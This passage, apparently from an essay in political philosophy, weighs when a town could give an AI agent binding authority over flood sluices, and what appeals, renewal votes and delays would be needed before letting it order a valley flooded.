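Binding decisions are easier to accept when the town delegates them separately. Suppose it lets the agent open the sluices whenever the river passes four metres, for up to 48 hours at a time. The mandate ends after a year unless 501 voters renew it, and the company that runs the agent pays for any damage the agent causes by mistake. This meets Raz's conditions if the agent's flood forecasts have been good. It would also satisfy most republicans if the town could actually shut the agent out of the controls. Those who object to classifying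 people have little to object to here, since the agent can open a sluice without judging anyone. Someone loyal to humanity might prefer that a human operate the sluices, but probably not if the human was slower and people drowned as a result.

The valley is different in nearly every way. Nobody can easily undo the flooding, no record shows that the agent weighs homes correctly, and a few families would bear most of the loss. Before any order became binding, an impartial body would need to hear those families' appeal, with the power to stop the digging as well as to compensate the families. If the town still wanted to give the agent the last word, it could delay any order to flood the valley by six months, during which 501 voters could cancel it. The agent's order would then be a proposal that took effect unless the town objected.
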